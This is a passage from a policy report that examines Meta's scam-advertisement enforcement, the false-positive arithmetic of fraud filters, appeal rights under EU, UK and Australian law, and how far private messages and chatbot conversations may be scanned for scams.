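If C / (C + H) is 0.95, then C is 19 times H, so Meta would be acting as though wrongly banning one honest advertiser were as bad as letting 19 scammers through.

Meta may never have done this calculation, and the penalty bids complicate it. Because the alternative to a ban is a surcharge, banning a scammer prevents only the harm they would still do after paying it. If the surcharge prevented half the harm and cost honest advertisers almost nothing, a 95% threshold would imply that C is about nine and a half times the scammer's full harm, which is still a very high value to put on avoiding false alarms.

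The threshold is easier to understand if H covers only the harm to Meta. Victims or their banks bear most scam losses, while Meta bears some damage to its reputation and perhaps a fine. In November 2024 its staff wrote that revenue from the riskier scam advertisements almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement". A 95% threshold might therefore suit Meta's interests but be much too high for everyone else. The economic argument for making platforms compensate victims is that it would add the victims' losses to the platform's H.

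The wider harm is hard to estimate. *Audited Auctions* (2026), which calculates when an advertising auction should audit its participants, uses an earlier estimate that a thousand views of spam cost users $1.53. Meta's staff estimated in December 2024 that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. At the spam rate, these would cost users about $8.4 billion a year, more than the $7 billion Meta earned from them. The true harm is probably far greater, because the spam estimate excludes savings lost to scams.

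### Strikes and revenue limits

Meta's documents also describe rules that let advertisers keep their accounts after repeated violations. A small advertiser could stay until Meta had flagged it for financial fraud at least eight times, and some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without losing access. Four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

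A platform has some reason to be careful with big customers, because wrongly banning one does more harm than wrongly banning a small one. But a big scammer also does more harm, so if both harms grow in proportion, the platform needs equally strong evidence to ban a large account or a small one. A larger account would then justify earlier review, but it wouldn't justify allowing 500 strikes unless the flags were nearly worthless as evidence.

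In the first half of 2025, Meta managers told the team vetting suspicious advertisers not to take actions that would cost the company a total of more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. The limit covered honest advertisements blocked by mistake as well as scams. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements it considered legally risky, so the team could have removed less than 4% of them by value. Once a team reaches such a limit, it has to leave even near-certain scammers alone.

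Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, although the manager in charge had written, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta's targets partly support Stone's account. The company planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would probably cost much more than 0.15% of revenue, though other teams and measures could have accounted for the difference.

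Meta also disputes the 10.1%. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate advertisements. In February 2026 Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, said "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of its 2024 revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). That would be $5 billion to $7 billion, close to the $7 billion a year given in Meta's own documents for high-risk scam advertisements. So the dispute is mostly about what else the 10.1% included.

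### Rules with gaps and reports without answers

Even a high probability of fraud does not lead to action if the company's rules allow the conduct. Meta's staff judged that 77% of the scam examples from Singapore's police broke the spirit of its policies but not the letter. In April 2025 they found $250,000 of cryptocurrency advertisements from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies "would not flag this account". Stone said that Meta removed the advertisements for other reasons. Gaps in the rules probably affect the software too, because it is trained on cases that reviewers have labelled as violations.

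In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. The staff hoped to reduce that share to 75%. These figures don't cover reports of advertisements.

In one case, a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme to her friends. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account, many of them from people who knew her. Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with her, invested C$40,000 and lost it. At least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta took the account offline. Meta declined to comment on the case.

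### The China team

Meta's advertising business in China is the closest thing to an experiment on stricter enforcement. The Chinese government blocks Facebook, but Chinese companies spent over $18 billion in 2024 advertising with Meta to people elsewhere. Meta calculated that 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It then set up a dedicated team, which used stricter enforcement tools and cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024.

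Late that year Meta asked the team to pause after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive), in the words of one document. Meta later disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

Stone told Reuters that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order staff to disband it, but told them to redouble their efforts worldwide. In a post quoted in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), he added that the teams had doubled their goal for reducing scams. He also said that Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months, and had reimposed the freeze on new agencies in late 2024 because so many misbehaved.

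The fall to 9% is good evidence that Meta could have detected much more than it did, because the team achieved it within six months. The later rise is harder to interpret, since the team closed and new agencies arrived at around the same time. The figures also cover all banned advertising, so they don't show how much of the change was in scams. At 2024 revenue, a fall of ten percentage points was worth up to $1.8 billion a year, or about 1.1% of Meta's total revenue. That is roughly seven times the 0.15% limit of early 2025.

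Some of the remaining problem came from accounts that received special treatment. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, which pass accounts on to smaller ones. When the software flagged an advertisement from one of these protected accounts, Meta kept showing it until a human reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Review is a much weaker safeguard if the advertisement stays up in the meantime. In May 2025 staff found 800 advertising accounts that had produced $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in a month, mostly from protected accounts. When asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled these accounts, a staff member replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the $28 million. Stone said these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed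 many dozens of accounts.

Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters journalists, tested the system in November 2025. He obtained accounts through resellers for $30 or less each, told the resellers he intended to break Meta's rules, and advertised a weekly return of 10%. The advertisements reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's AI tool suggested improving them with lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Ofcom's proposed tests of advertising tools should find this kind of weakness.

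Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity work, told Lazarus that a platform could measure how often each partner's ads break the rules and drop the worst partners. Meta instead began paying agencies lower commissions if they brought in too many bad ads, which seems to have changed little.

### Measuring scams from outside

Regulators checking Meta's performance often search its public advertisement library. According to the Reuters article in Carrier Management, Meta deleted scams that Japanese officials were likely to find there, then built keyword lists for other countries that would "mimic what regulators may search for". Staff described the aim as changing the "prevalence perception" of scams. They wanted such advertisements to be "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists.

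Meta also changed the library so that searches show only active advertisements by default, which hides scams Meta has already removed. Meta's software rechecks every advertisement that comes up in a search and may delete it, so one search can remove evidence that the next person would have found. Deleting these scams removes them from the platform, as Stone says, but scams worded differently from officials' searches can remain just as common.

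A low count in the library is therefore weak evidence that scams are rare, although a high count is still informative. BEUC's consumer groups found hundreds of suspicious advertisements on Meta's platforms in the winter of 2025–26, after Meta had begun using the method in Europe. A better test would use a random sample of the advertisements that users saw, which only Meta can supply unless a regulator obtains the data.

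User reports are another possible measure, but they depend on people thinking it worthwhile to report. Stone said that reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much that fall is worth celebrating. People whose reports were ignored may stop sending them, though that would not easily explain such a large fall. Meta now uses AI to help measure how common rule-breaking content is, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) promises to include the results in the next reports. An outsider would still need to check the sample.

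### What Meta changed in 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The share was 55% in 2024. Whether an advertiser must be verified depends on where it shows its ads, whether it has broken rules before and whether its type of ad attracts abuse. Asked why the goal was not 100%, Meta said the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*.

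This is a substantial change for Meta, whose managers had decided to accept universal verification only where the law required it. But the remaining 10% of revenue would be about $20 billion a year at 2025 levels, which is more than Amin's estimate for all real scams in 2024. The result therefore depends on how well Meta can tell low-risk businesses from scammers posing as them. The plan also resembles Meta's earlier "playbook", which recommended voluntary verification, and then compulsory checks for "new and risky" advertisers, to delay a legal requirement.

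Meta is also testing warnings about friend requests from suspicious accounts, such as those with few mutual friends or in another country. A mistaken warning harms an honest person much less than a ban, so C is small and Meta can act on much weaker evidence.

On 16 March Meta signed a voluntary industry accord against scams with other companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission still issued preliminary findings against Meta in December. *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (Markovic, 2026) reports Stone's response that the Commission overlooks work that users don't see. The March announcement does not give Meta's current threshold for banning an advertiser, or how often its software is wrong.

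## How many legitimate users do scam filters hit?

Even without Meta's error rates, we can roughly estimate how many honest advertisers a scam filter might block. Scams make up a small share of what most services handle, so a filter that wrongly flags only 1% of honest users can still flag more honest users than scammers.

### A million advertisements

Suppose a platform screens 1,000,000 advertisements, of which 0.5% are fraudulent. Its filter catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are hypothetical.

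| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 4,500 | 9,950 | 14,450 |
| Let through | 500 | 985,050 | 985,550 |

The filter's precision, meaning the share of flagged items that really are fraudulent, is 4,500 out of 14,450, or 31%. It is wrong about only one honest advertisement in a hundred, but there are 199 honest advertisements for every scam. In general, if s is the share of advertisements that are scams, d the share of scams the filter catches and f the share of honest advertisements it wrongly flags, then

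precision = s × d / (s × d + (1 − s) × f).

Precision therefore depends on how common scams are as well as on how good the filter is. Large companies told Ofcom that fraudulent advertisements account for between almost none and about 2% of their UK ad views. The same filter would have a precision of 65% at a fraud rate of 2%, and 8% at 0.1%.

If the platform blocks everything the filter flags, it stops 4,500 scams and takes down more than twice as many honest advertisements. Having people check the flagged advertisements first would take about 1,200 hours at five minutes each. Reviewers who judge 95% of cases correctly would remove 4,275 scams and about 500 honest advertisements, so roughly one removal in ten would still be wrong.

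The platform could also require stronger evidence before it acts. To catch 90% of scams and have 95% of its automatic blocks be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one honest advertisement in 4,200. In practice, a threshold that strict would miss more scams, as Meta's does.

### A hundred million conversations

An AI provider's filter would have much lower precision if scams are as rare among its conversations as they probably are. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a provider screens 100 million conversations a day and that 1 in 100,000 is used for a scam. Its filter is better than the platform's, catching 95% of the scam conversations and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. Each day it would correctly flag 950 conversations and wrongly flag about 100,000, a precision of just under 1%.

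Banning accounts automatically on a single flag would make little sense here. Under the cost rule for thresholds, it would be worthwhile only if missing a scam conversation did more than 105 times as much harm as a wrongful ban. That is conceivable, since some scams take people's life savings, but one conversation is usually a small part of a scam, and the scammer could continue with another model.

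Having people read every flagged conversation isn't practical either. At five minutes each, this would take more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days, and they would read about 105 innocent people's conversations for every scam they found.

A second, slower check that kept 95% of the real cases and cleared 99% of the false alarms would leave about 900 scam conversations and 1,000 innocent ones each day, which a small team could review. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

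The provider can also judge accounts instead of single conversations. If false flags fell at random, an honest user with 20 conversations would have roughly a 1 in 900,000 chance of getting three or more, while someone who used all 20 for scams would almost certainly reach three. But a novelist writing about a con man, or a bank employee who writes sample phishing messages for staff training, would set off the filter repeatedly, so rules that count flags per account are most likely to ban people like these by mistake.

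### What appeals show

The best measured evidence comes from the EU, where users can appeal a platform's decision to remove their content, make it less visible or suspend their account. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million such decisions through the platforms' internal systems in the Act's first two years. Platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million.

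The largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 suggest a higher rate. Platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39%) of the 45.3 million complaints they ruled on. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total, and Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but not how many succeeded.

These figures show that platforms make mistakes on a very large scale, but they are not error rates. People who know they broke the rules may not bother to appeal, which would push the reversal rate up. Scammers may appeal more often than honest users because advertising is their livelihood, which would push it down. If 10% of the honest advertisers and 30% of the scammers in the first illustration appealed, a platform that decided every appeal correctly would reverse 42% of the appealed decisions, although 69% of its flags were wrong.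 Nearly 9,000 honest advertisements would stay blocked because their advertisers didn't appeal.

The EU totals also cover every kind of content, so they don't give separate figures for scams. That may improve now that platforms have to report in a common format. CADE Project's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data* says the format makes it easier to compare how much content platforms moderate in particular areas, including scams and fraud. But the number of removals still doesn't show how many were mistakes. If 1% of the 159 million scam advertisements that Meta says it removed in 2025 were legitimate, it made about 1.6 million mistakes, and outsiders couldn't tell from its total.

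Disputes over mass suspensions are similarly hard to use as evidence. In June 2025, people who ran Facebook groups on topics such as parenting and pets complained that Meta had suddenly suspended many of the groups, and Meta blamed a technical error. The episode shows that one fault in an automated system can hit many innocent users at once, but the suspensions were not mainly about fraud, so we can't use them to estimate how often scam filters do this.

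Research on over-removal goes back further in Germany, which passed its Network Enforcement Act in 2017. Large social networks had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint or risk fines of up to €50 million, and critics predicted that they would delete lawful posts to avoid fines. Researchers never fully settled whether they did, partly because the companies reported how many posts they removed but not how many of those were lawful. The Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the German law, which mainly covered hate speech and threats. Unlike most fraud, these can often be judged from the post itself.

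To measure a scam filter's false alarms, someone independent would have to investigate a random sample of the advertisements and accounts it blocked. There seems to be no such public study for any large platform. There also seems to be none of false alarms among people who use AI models, where outsiders cannot see what the provider flagged.

### Reasons, appeals and a second opinion

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes content or suspends an account must tell the user what facts it relied on, what law or rule it applied, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it. This duty does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. The exception makes sense for real spammers, since an explanation would help them get past the filter next time. But an honest business whose advertisements are mistaken for spam also loses the right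 to an explanation.

The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. In practice, the process can be hard to use. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made binding Meta's promises to simplify reports and appeals on Facebook and Instagram within four months. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) says that users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20.

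If the internal complaint fails, the user can go to an independent dispute body. There are eleven of these, all currently free for users, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). The platform pays whether it wins or loses. The legal scholar Martin Husovec described the idea as a "second opinion" that would give platforms a reason to moderate better. But the bodies cannot force a platform to accept their decisions, and Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fee structure now rewards quantity over quality.

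The outside bodies also review few cases compared with the platforms. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) mentions more than 1,800 cases they reviewed, against 165 million internal appeals. Even if the true number of outside cases is several times higher, nearly all reversals come from the platform that made the mistake.

Users get no compensation through any of these routes for the time their accounts were closed, which matters more to a shop that missed its busiest month than to someone who lost a holiday photo.

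### Lawful businesses that look risky

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework deals with mistaken blocks partly by protecting companies from liability for them. A customer cannot successfully sue a bank, telecoms company or platform for blocking a suspected scam while the company investigates, as long as it acts in good faith, responds proportionately and promptly lifts the block if it finds no scam. This protection ends when the company decides whether the activity is a scam or after 28 days, whichever comes first.

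The time limit is sensible because it gives the company a reason to finish its investigation. Without any protection, a bank that held a payment could face a claim from the customer for holding it and another from a victim for letting a similar payment through. But 28 days is a long time for a small business to go without its account. The protection only shifts the loss from a mistake to the customer and gives them nothing in return.

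The Australian crypto industry is more worried about companies refusing whole groups of customers. The Digital Economy Council of Australia warns in its June 2026 submission, *Scams Prevention Framework*, that the draft code gives banks a strong incentive to treat every transfer to a crypto business as high-risk. Banks can incur civil penalties if they fail to identify and limit risky transactions, but they lose little by refusing lawful ones. This would lead to more debanking, which means closing or refusing accounts for lawful businesses because of their sector. The Australian government accepted in 2023 that debanking harms competition and especially affects crypto exchanges, financial technology firms and money-transfer businesses.

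The council is a lobby group with an obvious interest, and it gives no count of businesses that have lost accounts because of the scam rules, most of which are not yet in force. Its argument about incentives is still plausible. The council also concedes that crypto has a scam problem, citing a Commonwealth Bank estimate that about one in three dollars scammed from Australians involves cryptocurrency.

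A third of scam money may pass through crypto, but the share of crypto transfers that are scams may be far lower. A bank needs the second figure to decide whether to block a transfer, because the precision of a filter depends on how rare scams are. That estimate alone therefore doesn't justify treating every crypto transfer as suspicious. The council asks banks to look at the details of each transaction, not just the type of business receiving the money. That would cost banks more but treat honest customers much more fairly.

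The council makes a similar complaint about the duty on platforms to check that advertisers hold any licence they need. Australia is still settling its licensing system for crypto businesses, so some lawful firms have no definitive licence to show. A cautious platform would refuse their advertisements. The problem should shrink once the licensing system is in place.

The Australian government has shown some awareness of these risks. The Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) asks whether small businesses that rely on platforms for advertising need additional safeguards. It also says the government will exclude misleading conduct by legitimate businesses from the definition of a scam, since consumer law already covers it. This exclusion should stop a dispute over an exaggerated claim from becoming a scam investigation.

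### How Ofcom weighs wrongly blocked advertisers

In the July 2026 impact assessment for its draft advertising code, Ofcom estimates that cutting people's exposure to fraudulent advertisements by 10% to 30% would save Britain £70 million to £240 million a year. It estimates that the measures it could price would cost each service £15 million to £45 million over ten years. It does not estimate what honest advertisers would lose when platforms block them by mistake. It lists such mistakes as one of several "frictions", which it expects an appeals process to reduce.

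Ofcom found that six companies each opened an average of about 400,000 new advertising accounts in a year. If the new checks wrongly shut out 1% of these, or 24,000 advertisers in total, each would have to lose about £2,900 a year to cancel out Ofcom's lowest estimate of the benefits. The 1% is an assumption, many of the advertisers would win their appeals, and some of their lost sales would go to other honest businesses. Leaving out these losses therefore probably doesn't overturn Ofcom's conclusion that the code is worthwhile, but they are large enough to deserve an estimate.

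The consultation is clearer about who would be affected. Small firms are the most likely to fail the checks, because a sole trader does not appear in the register of companies and may have no email address at a business domain. Ofcom notes that small advertisers may also have only the appeal form to correct a mistake, while large ones often have an account manager at the platform. It also warns that even small error rates in automated moderation can produce a significant number of false positives.

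Ofcom accepts that some platforms will remove honest advertisements as a precaution, and says that this risk comes from the Act and "cannot be mitigated entirely". It is partly reassured because platforms want advertising revenue. That argument works well for big advertisers, but a platform earns so little from a single small shop that examining its appeal may cost more than losing its business.

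Under the draft code, platforms need stronger evidence before taking harsher action, which partly fits the arithmetic. If a platform merely suspects an account, it should restrict it, for example by reviewing each advertisement before it runs. Once the platform decides that an advertiser has posted a fraudulent advertisement, it should ban the advertiser. Ofcom rejected a softer system of warnings and strikes, like those Google and Microsoft use for many violations, because scammers could keep advertising until they ran out of strikes.

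This is reasonable for professional scammers, but it makes each mistake more harmful. A ban on Facebook would also cover Instagram if the advertiser uses the same account for both. Some of the offences the code covers, such as promoting a financial product without the right approval, do not require intent to deceive, so a platform could ban an honest firm for a technical breach. If the platform has judged the advertisement correctly, the firm can appeal only by arguing that the ban hit the wrong account holder or that someone else had taken over the account. It can't argue that it made an honest mistake and has fixed it. Ofcom has asked whether other exceptional circumstances would justify lifting a ban, and an honest mistake that the firm has fixed looks like one.

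When an appeal succeeds, the platform should restore the advertiser's position as far as possible and, where it can, stop its software from taking down the same advertisement again. Ofcom wants platforms to decide appeals "promptly" but sets no deadline. British data protection law also requires companies to have safeguards in place when they make fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person.

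Ofcom has not yet assessed how automated detection of scam advertisements, the measure likely to cause the most mistakes, would affect advertisers' rights. It left that to its delayed consultation on the subject. Errors by the software that platforms use voluntarily already harm honest advertisers, to an unknown extent.

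## How much private communication may be scanned?

Few people object when a platform's software checks advertisements for fraud, because advertisers want strangers to see them. Messages are more sensitive, but fraudsters use them even more than advertisements, which 20% of scam victims named in a 2023 Ofcom survey. Checking only public content misses conversations like the Hong Kong physiotherapist's on WhatsApp, but if platforms also scan messages, most of the messages they scan will belong to innocent people.

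### EU limits on governments and on companies

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's ban on general monitoring, stops governments from making a platform search generally for signs of illegal activity, but they may order it to look for something specific. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled in an Austrian politician's case against Facebook that a national court could order the company to remove copies of a defamatory post, even with slightly different wording, as long as Facebook didn't have to judge each copy afresh. Orders like this would do little against scams, because each new fake expert uses a different name and app.

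Companies may still search their own services voluntarily without losing the safe harbour. The ban also allowed the Commission to suggest proactive searches as one way for Meta to reduce its risks.

The ePrivacy Directive gives private messages further protection, as it normally limits how messaging services themselves may process what their users write, according to CADE Project's *End of Legal Exemption for Identifying Child Abuse Content in Private Communications*. A temporary exemption let them scan for child sexual abuse material, but it lapsed on 3 April 2026. European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that 311 members voted against the Commission's proposed extension, 228 voted for it and 92 abstained.

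The European Parliament had wanted a shorter and narrower extension. That version would have let software look for patterns in text that pointed to abuse, but not work out what the messages were about. Software could have searched for grooming or previously unknown images only after a specific report. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced they would go on scanning without the exemption. CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that the EU later restored the exemption until 2028.

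The exemption does not cover fraud. A service that wanted to scan Europeans' messages for investment scams would probably need their consent or a new law. Parliament's reluctance to allow scanning for child abuse suggests that such a law will not come soon. Parliament's condition about patterns would also be hard to meet, because a friendly chat about shares contains few patterns that reveal a scam.

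### What Ofcom may recommend

In the blog post *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, the lawyer Smith (2025) argues that Britain is moving away from the EU because the Online Safety Act's preventive duties are the sort of monitoring obligation that EU law prohibits. This is a fair description of the rules for public posts, but Britain has its own limit on scanning private messages.

Schedule 4 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom recommend "proactive technology" in its codes, but not to analyse privately communicated content or its metadata. A similar limit applies when Ofcom orders a company to fix a breach. Under section 231 of the Act, proactive technology includes software that judges content, profiles users or identifies behaviour. Ofcom therefore probably can't recommend that WhatsApp count how many strangers an account writes to, even though this wouldn't require reading messages.

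WhatsApp may do this voluntarily, and its general duties on fraud still apply to private messages. Checking a message's content after someone reports it does not count as proactive, so reports remain the codes' main way to deal with scams in private chats.

When deciding whether a chat is private, Ofcom has to consider how many people in the UK can see the content, what restricts access to it, and how easily people can forward it. An investment group with several thousand members and an open invitation link might well count as public, even in a messaging app.

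### Every text message, but only for known scams

Mobile networks face stricter rules because Ofcom regulates them under a different law. Ofcom's *Combatting mobile messaging scams* (2026) requires operators to collect reports of web links and phone numbers that scammers use, and to automatically block texts containing those links or numbers. The rules take effect on 18 January 2027 for texts between individuals and on 15 July 2027 for texts from businesses.

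The software will search every text, but only for items on a list. Ofcom says it is not requiring operators to assess the contents of all messages with broader, probabilistic methods. Operators build the list from messages that people have reported and so agreed to have reviewed. Anyone affected by a block can challenge it, and operators must monitor how often they block legitimate messages.

Ofcom estimates that operators already block at least 600 million suspected scam texts a year, some of them with AI tools, so the rules mainly bring weaker operators up to a minimum standard. The rules will miss a scammer who texts "Hi, is this Anna?" from a new number and suggests moving to WhatsApp, because that message contains nothing anyone has reported.

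Messaging apps fall outside these rules. If a scammer sends the same reported link by text and by WhatsApp, the phone network has to block the text, but Ofcom is not allowed to recommend that WhatsApp search for the link in its messages. This difference is hard to justify on privacy grounds, since people expect both kinds of message to be confidential. The rules differ because Parliament regulated phone networks and online services at different times.

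### The power that reaches private messages

Ofcom can order a service to scan private messages only by issuing a technology notice, a power Parliament did not extend to fraud. A notice can require the service to use accredited software to find terrorism content in public posts, or child sexual abuse content in public posts and private messages. For child sexual abuse content, it can also require the company to try to develop such software.

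Even for these crimes, the procedure is demanding. According to its annual report on the power (Ofcom, 2026), Ofcom must obtain a report from an independent expert, warn the company and hear its reply before issuing a notice. It must also consider the effects on free expression and privacy, and be satisfied that the notice is necessary and proportionate. Ofcom still could not use the power in February 2026 because the government had not approved minimum standards of accuracy for the software. The government published them on 4 September in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

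The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) rely on an audit. The developer answers a set of questions and receives five points for each answer with robust and comprehensive evidence, one point if the evidence has notable limitations, and otherwise none. For the performance objective, which includes the false positive rate, the software needs 80% of the available points, so the developer needs full marks on at least three-quarters of that objective's questions, even if every other answer earns one point.

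The draft sets no maximum false positive rate. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom also rejected compulsory independent testing. This leaves a lot to the auditors' judgement and would be a poor model for detecting fraud. WhatsApp said in 2020 that it carried about 100 billion messages a day, so wrongly flagging one message in a million would produce about 100,000 false positives a day.

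### Encryption and scanning on the phone

End-to-end encryption would obstruct most scanning even if the law allowed it. The sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, and the company carrying the message cannot read it. To scan such messages, the company must either weaken the encryption or have the phone check each message before encrypting it. Computer Weekly's *The UK’s Online Safety Act explained* lists the threat to encryption among the controversies over the Act.

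In 2021 Apple planned to take the second approach by having iPhones compare photos with a list of fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. Security researchers and privacy groups objected that governments could demand that Apple add other material to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

Phones can also scan messages on behalf of the recipient. Since 2025 Google's Messages app has used an AI model on some Android phones to warn people when a conversation looks like a scam, and Google says the conversation stays on the phone. This approach suits fraud particularly well, because the victim would want to know. But if the warning goes only to the recipient, the scammer can still target other people.

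### Software that decides, and suspicions that travel

Data protection law limits how far a company that scans messages or accounts can let software act on the results. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Exceptions include decisions the person has consented to and decisions necessary for a contract, but in those cases the person must be able to ask for human review and contest the result.

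A brief look by an employee may not be enough to avoid this rule. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court heard from Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. A platform whose reviewers approve thousands of automatic flags a day could face the same finding. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2025 but kept the right to human review.

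The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a fraud score that one company passes to another.

Australia is about to require much more sharing of this kind, because the competition regulator will be able to pass on the scam information that companies report to it. The Australian Treasury has asked whether its draft rules and codes strike the right balance between effective regulation and personal privacy. But it hadn't yet drafted the rules on what companies must share, which probably matter most for privacy. The Treasury also asked telecoms companies whether message content contains other signs of scams that would help detect them.

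### The argument over wider scanning

Consumer groups want more scanning mainly because most fraud goes unreported. The consumer group Which? points out that victims reported only about 13% of frauds to the police or the national reporting centre in 2023. It told Ofcom that the public interest in preventing fraud justifies some limits on free expression.

Which? cited a test it ran with Demos Consulting in 2023 as evidence that software can help. Researchers labelled advertisements from Meta's library for risky features, such as "guaranteed" returns, and trained software to recognise them. The software flagged 186 of 6,357 advertisements. People checked 100 of those and found that 9 had been wrongly flagged.

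That is good precision, but the software seems to have missed most of the risky advertisements. People who examined 1,319 advertisements without the software found risky features in 43%. If the larger set was similar, it contained about 2,700 such advertisements, and the software found roughly 170 of them, or 6%. The test therefore supports using software to find some risky advertisements for human reviewers, but not relying on it to find most of them.

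None of the three changes Which? asked Ofcom to make mentions private messages, and Ofcom's 2025 proposals on fraud detection excluded them. The disagreement with privacy groups is therefore partly about where scanning might lead. Open Rights Group's *The Online Safety Act is Coming for Livestreaming* objects that proactive technology will make services gather and process more data about their users. Open Rights Group also organised 782 of the more than 800 responses to Ofcom's consultation on technology notices, all in support of encryption. These responses show that the campaign was well organised, but they are weak evidence of public opinion.

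A different objection concerns accuracy. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a version of Smith's article for technology lawyers, argues that software which has only a post and some other data from the platform will always lack context. For fraud, this objection and Open Rights Group's reinforce each other, because a company that wants to judge context better has to collect more about the people it checks. For public posts and advertisements, the extra collection seems justified, because the people who post them chose to address strangers and the platform already has much of the information. For private messages, the privacy groups have the better argument, because collecting more would mean building a record of who talks to whom about money.

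### What kind of communication is a prompt?

A conversation with a chatbot probably isn't a private message in law, even if it feels like one to the user. EU law defines messaging services as those through which a limited number of people communicate with recipients they choose. A chatbot isn't a person, so the special protection for messages probably doesn't cover a conversation with one. British law is similar because the Online Safety Act's limit on scanning private content concerns what users share with other users. The EU messaging rules and the Act therefore neither require providers to scan one-to-one chatbot conversations nor prevent them from doing so.

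If the British government extends the Act to such chatbots, it will have to decide whether Ofcom may recommend scanning conversations with them. Under the existing tests, a chat that only one person can see would be about as private as content can be.

American courts have treated conversations with chatbots as company records that opponents in a lawsuit can demand. In November 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give the New York Times and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for their copyright case. How long a provider keeps its logs therefore matters to users' privacy even if no employee reads them.

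In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist compares chats with emails and documents in cloud storage. He argues that if the law made chatbot companies monitor what users write and report it at a low threshold, the same standard would presumably apply to nearly everything people write. He accepts that companies need to monitor for danger, and wants the law to make them publish their rules. The comparison works well for what users write but less well for the chatbot's replies, because an email company doesn't write its users' emails.

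Data protection law distinguishes between two situations that can trigger the same filter. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether an online investment expert is genuine, and pastes in the expert's messages along with details of his savings and divorce. The chatbot's provider decides how to use this information, so under the GDPR it is the "controller" and is directly responsible to him. An investment-scam filter could easily flag his conversation because it contains a complete scam script, and a reviewer would then read about his divorce.

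If a bank sends 10,000 customer complaints about scams through an API for a model to summarise, the bank is normally the controller, and the AI provider is a "processor" that handles the data on the bank's instructions. The customers have never dealt with the provider and may not know it exists. If the provider examines the complaints for its own purposes, such as finding misuse, it may become a controller for that use and need its own legal justification. Preventing fraud may well qualify, but the bank could reasonably object to strangers reading its customers' complaints. The complaints are both the bank's business records and its customers' personal data, so a rule for private messages would suit them poorly.

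Encryption is much less of an obstacle for AI providers, because the model normally needs readable text to answer. But companies can choose to limit their own access to that text. Apple in 2024 and WhatsApp in 2025 introduced systems that run AI models on sealed servers, which are supposed to prevent even the operator from reading the requests. If this design became common, AI providers would have much the same difficulty scanning conversations as encrypted messaging services do.

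### Finding scammers without reading everything

Providers can also monitor misuse in ways that expose fewer conversations to staff. These methods are useful against careless or large operations but much less so against one skilled person, such as a scammer who uses a single account, asks for one friendly note about the stock market at a time, and never mentions a victim or a payment.
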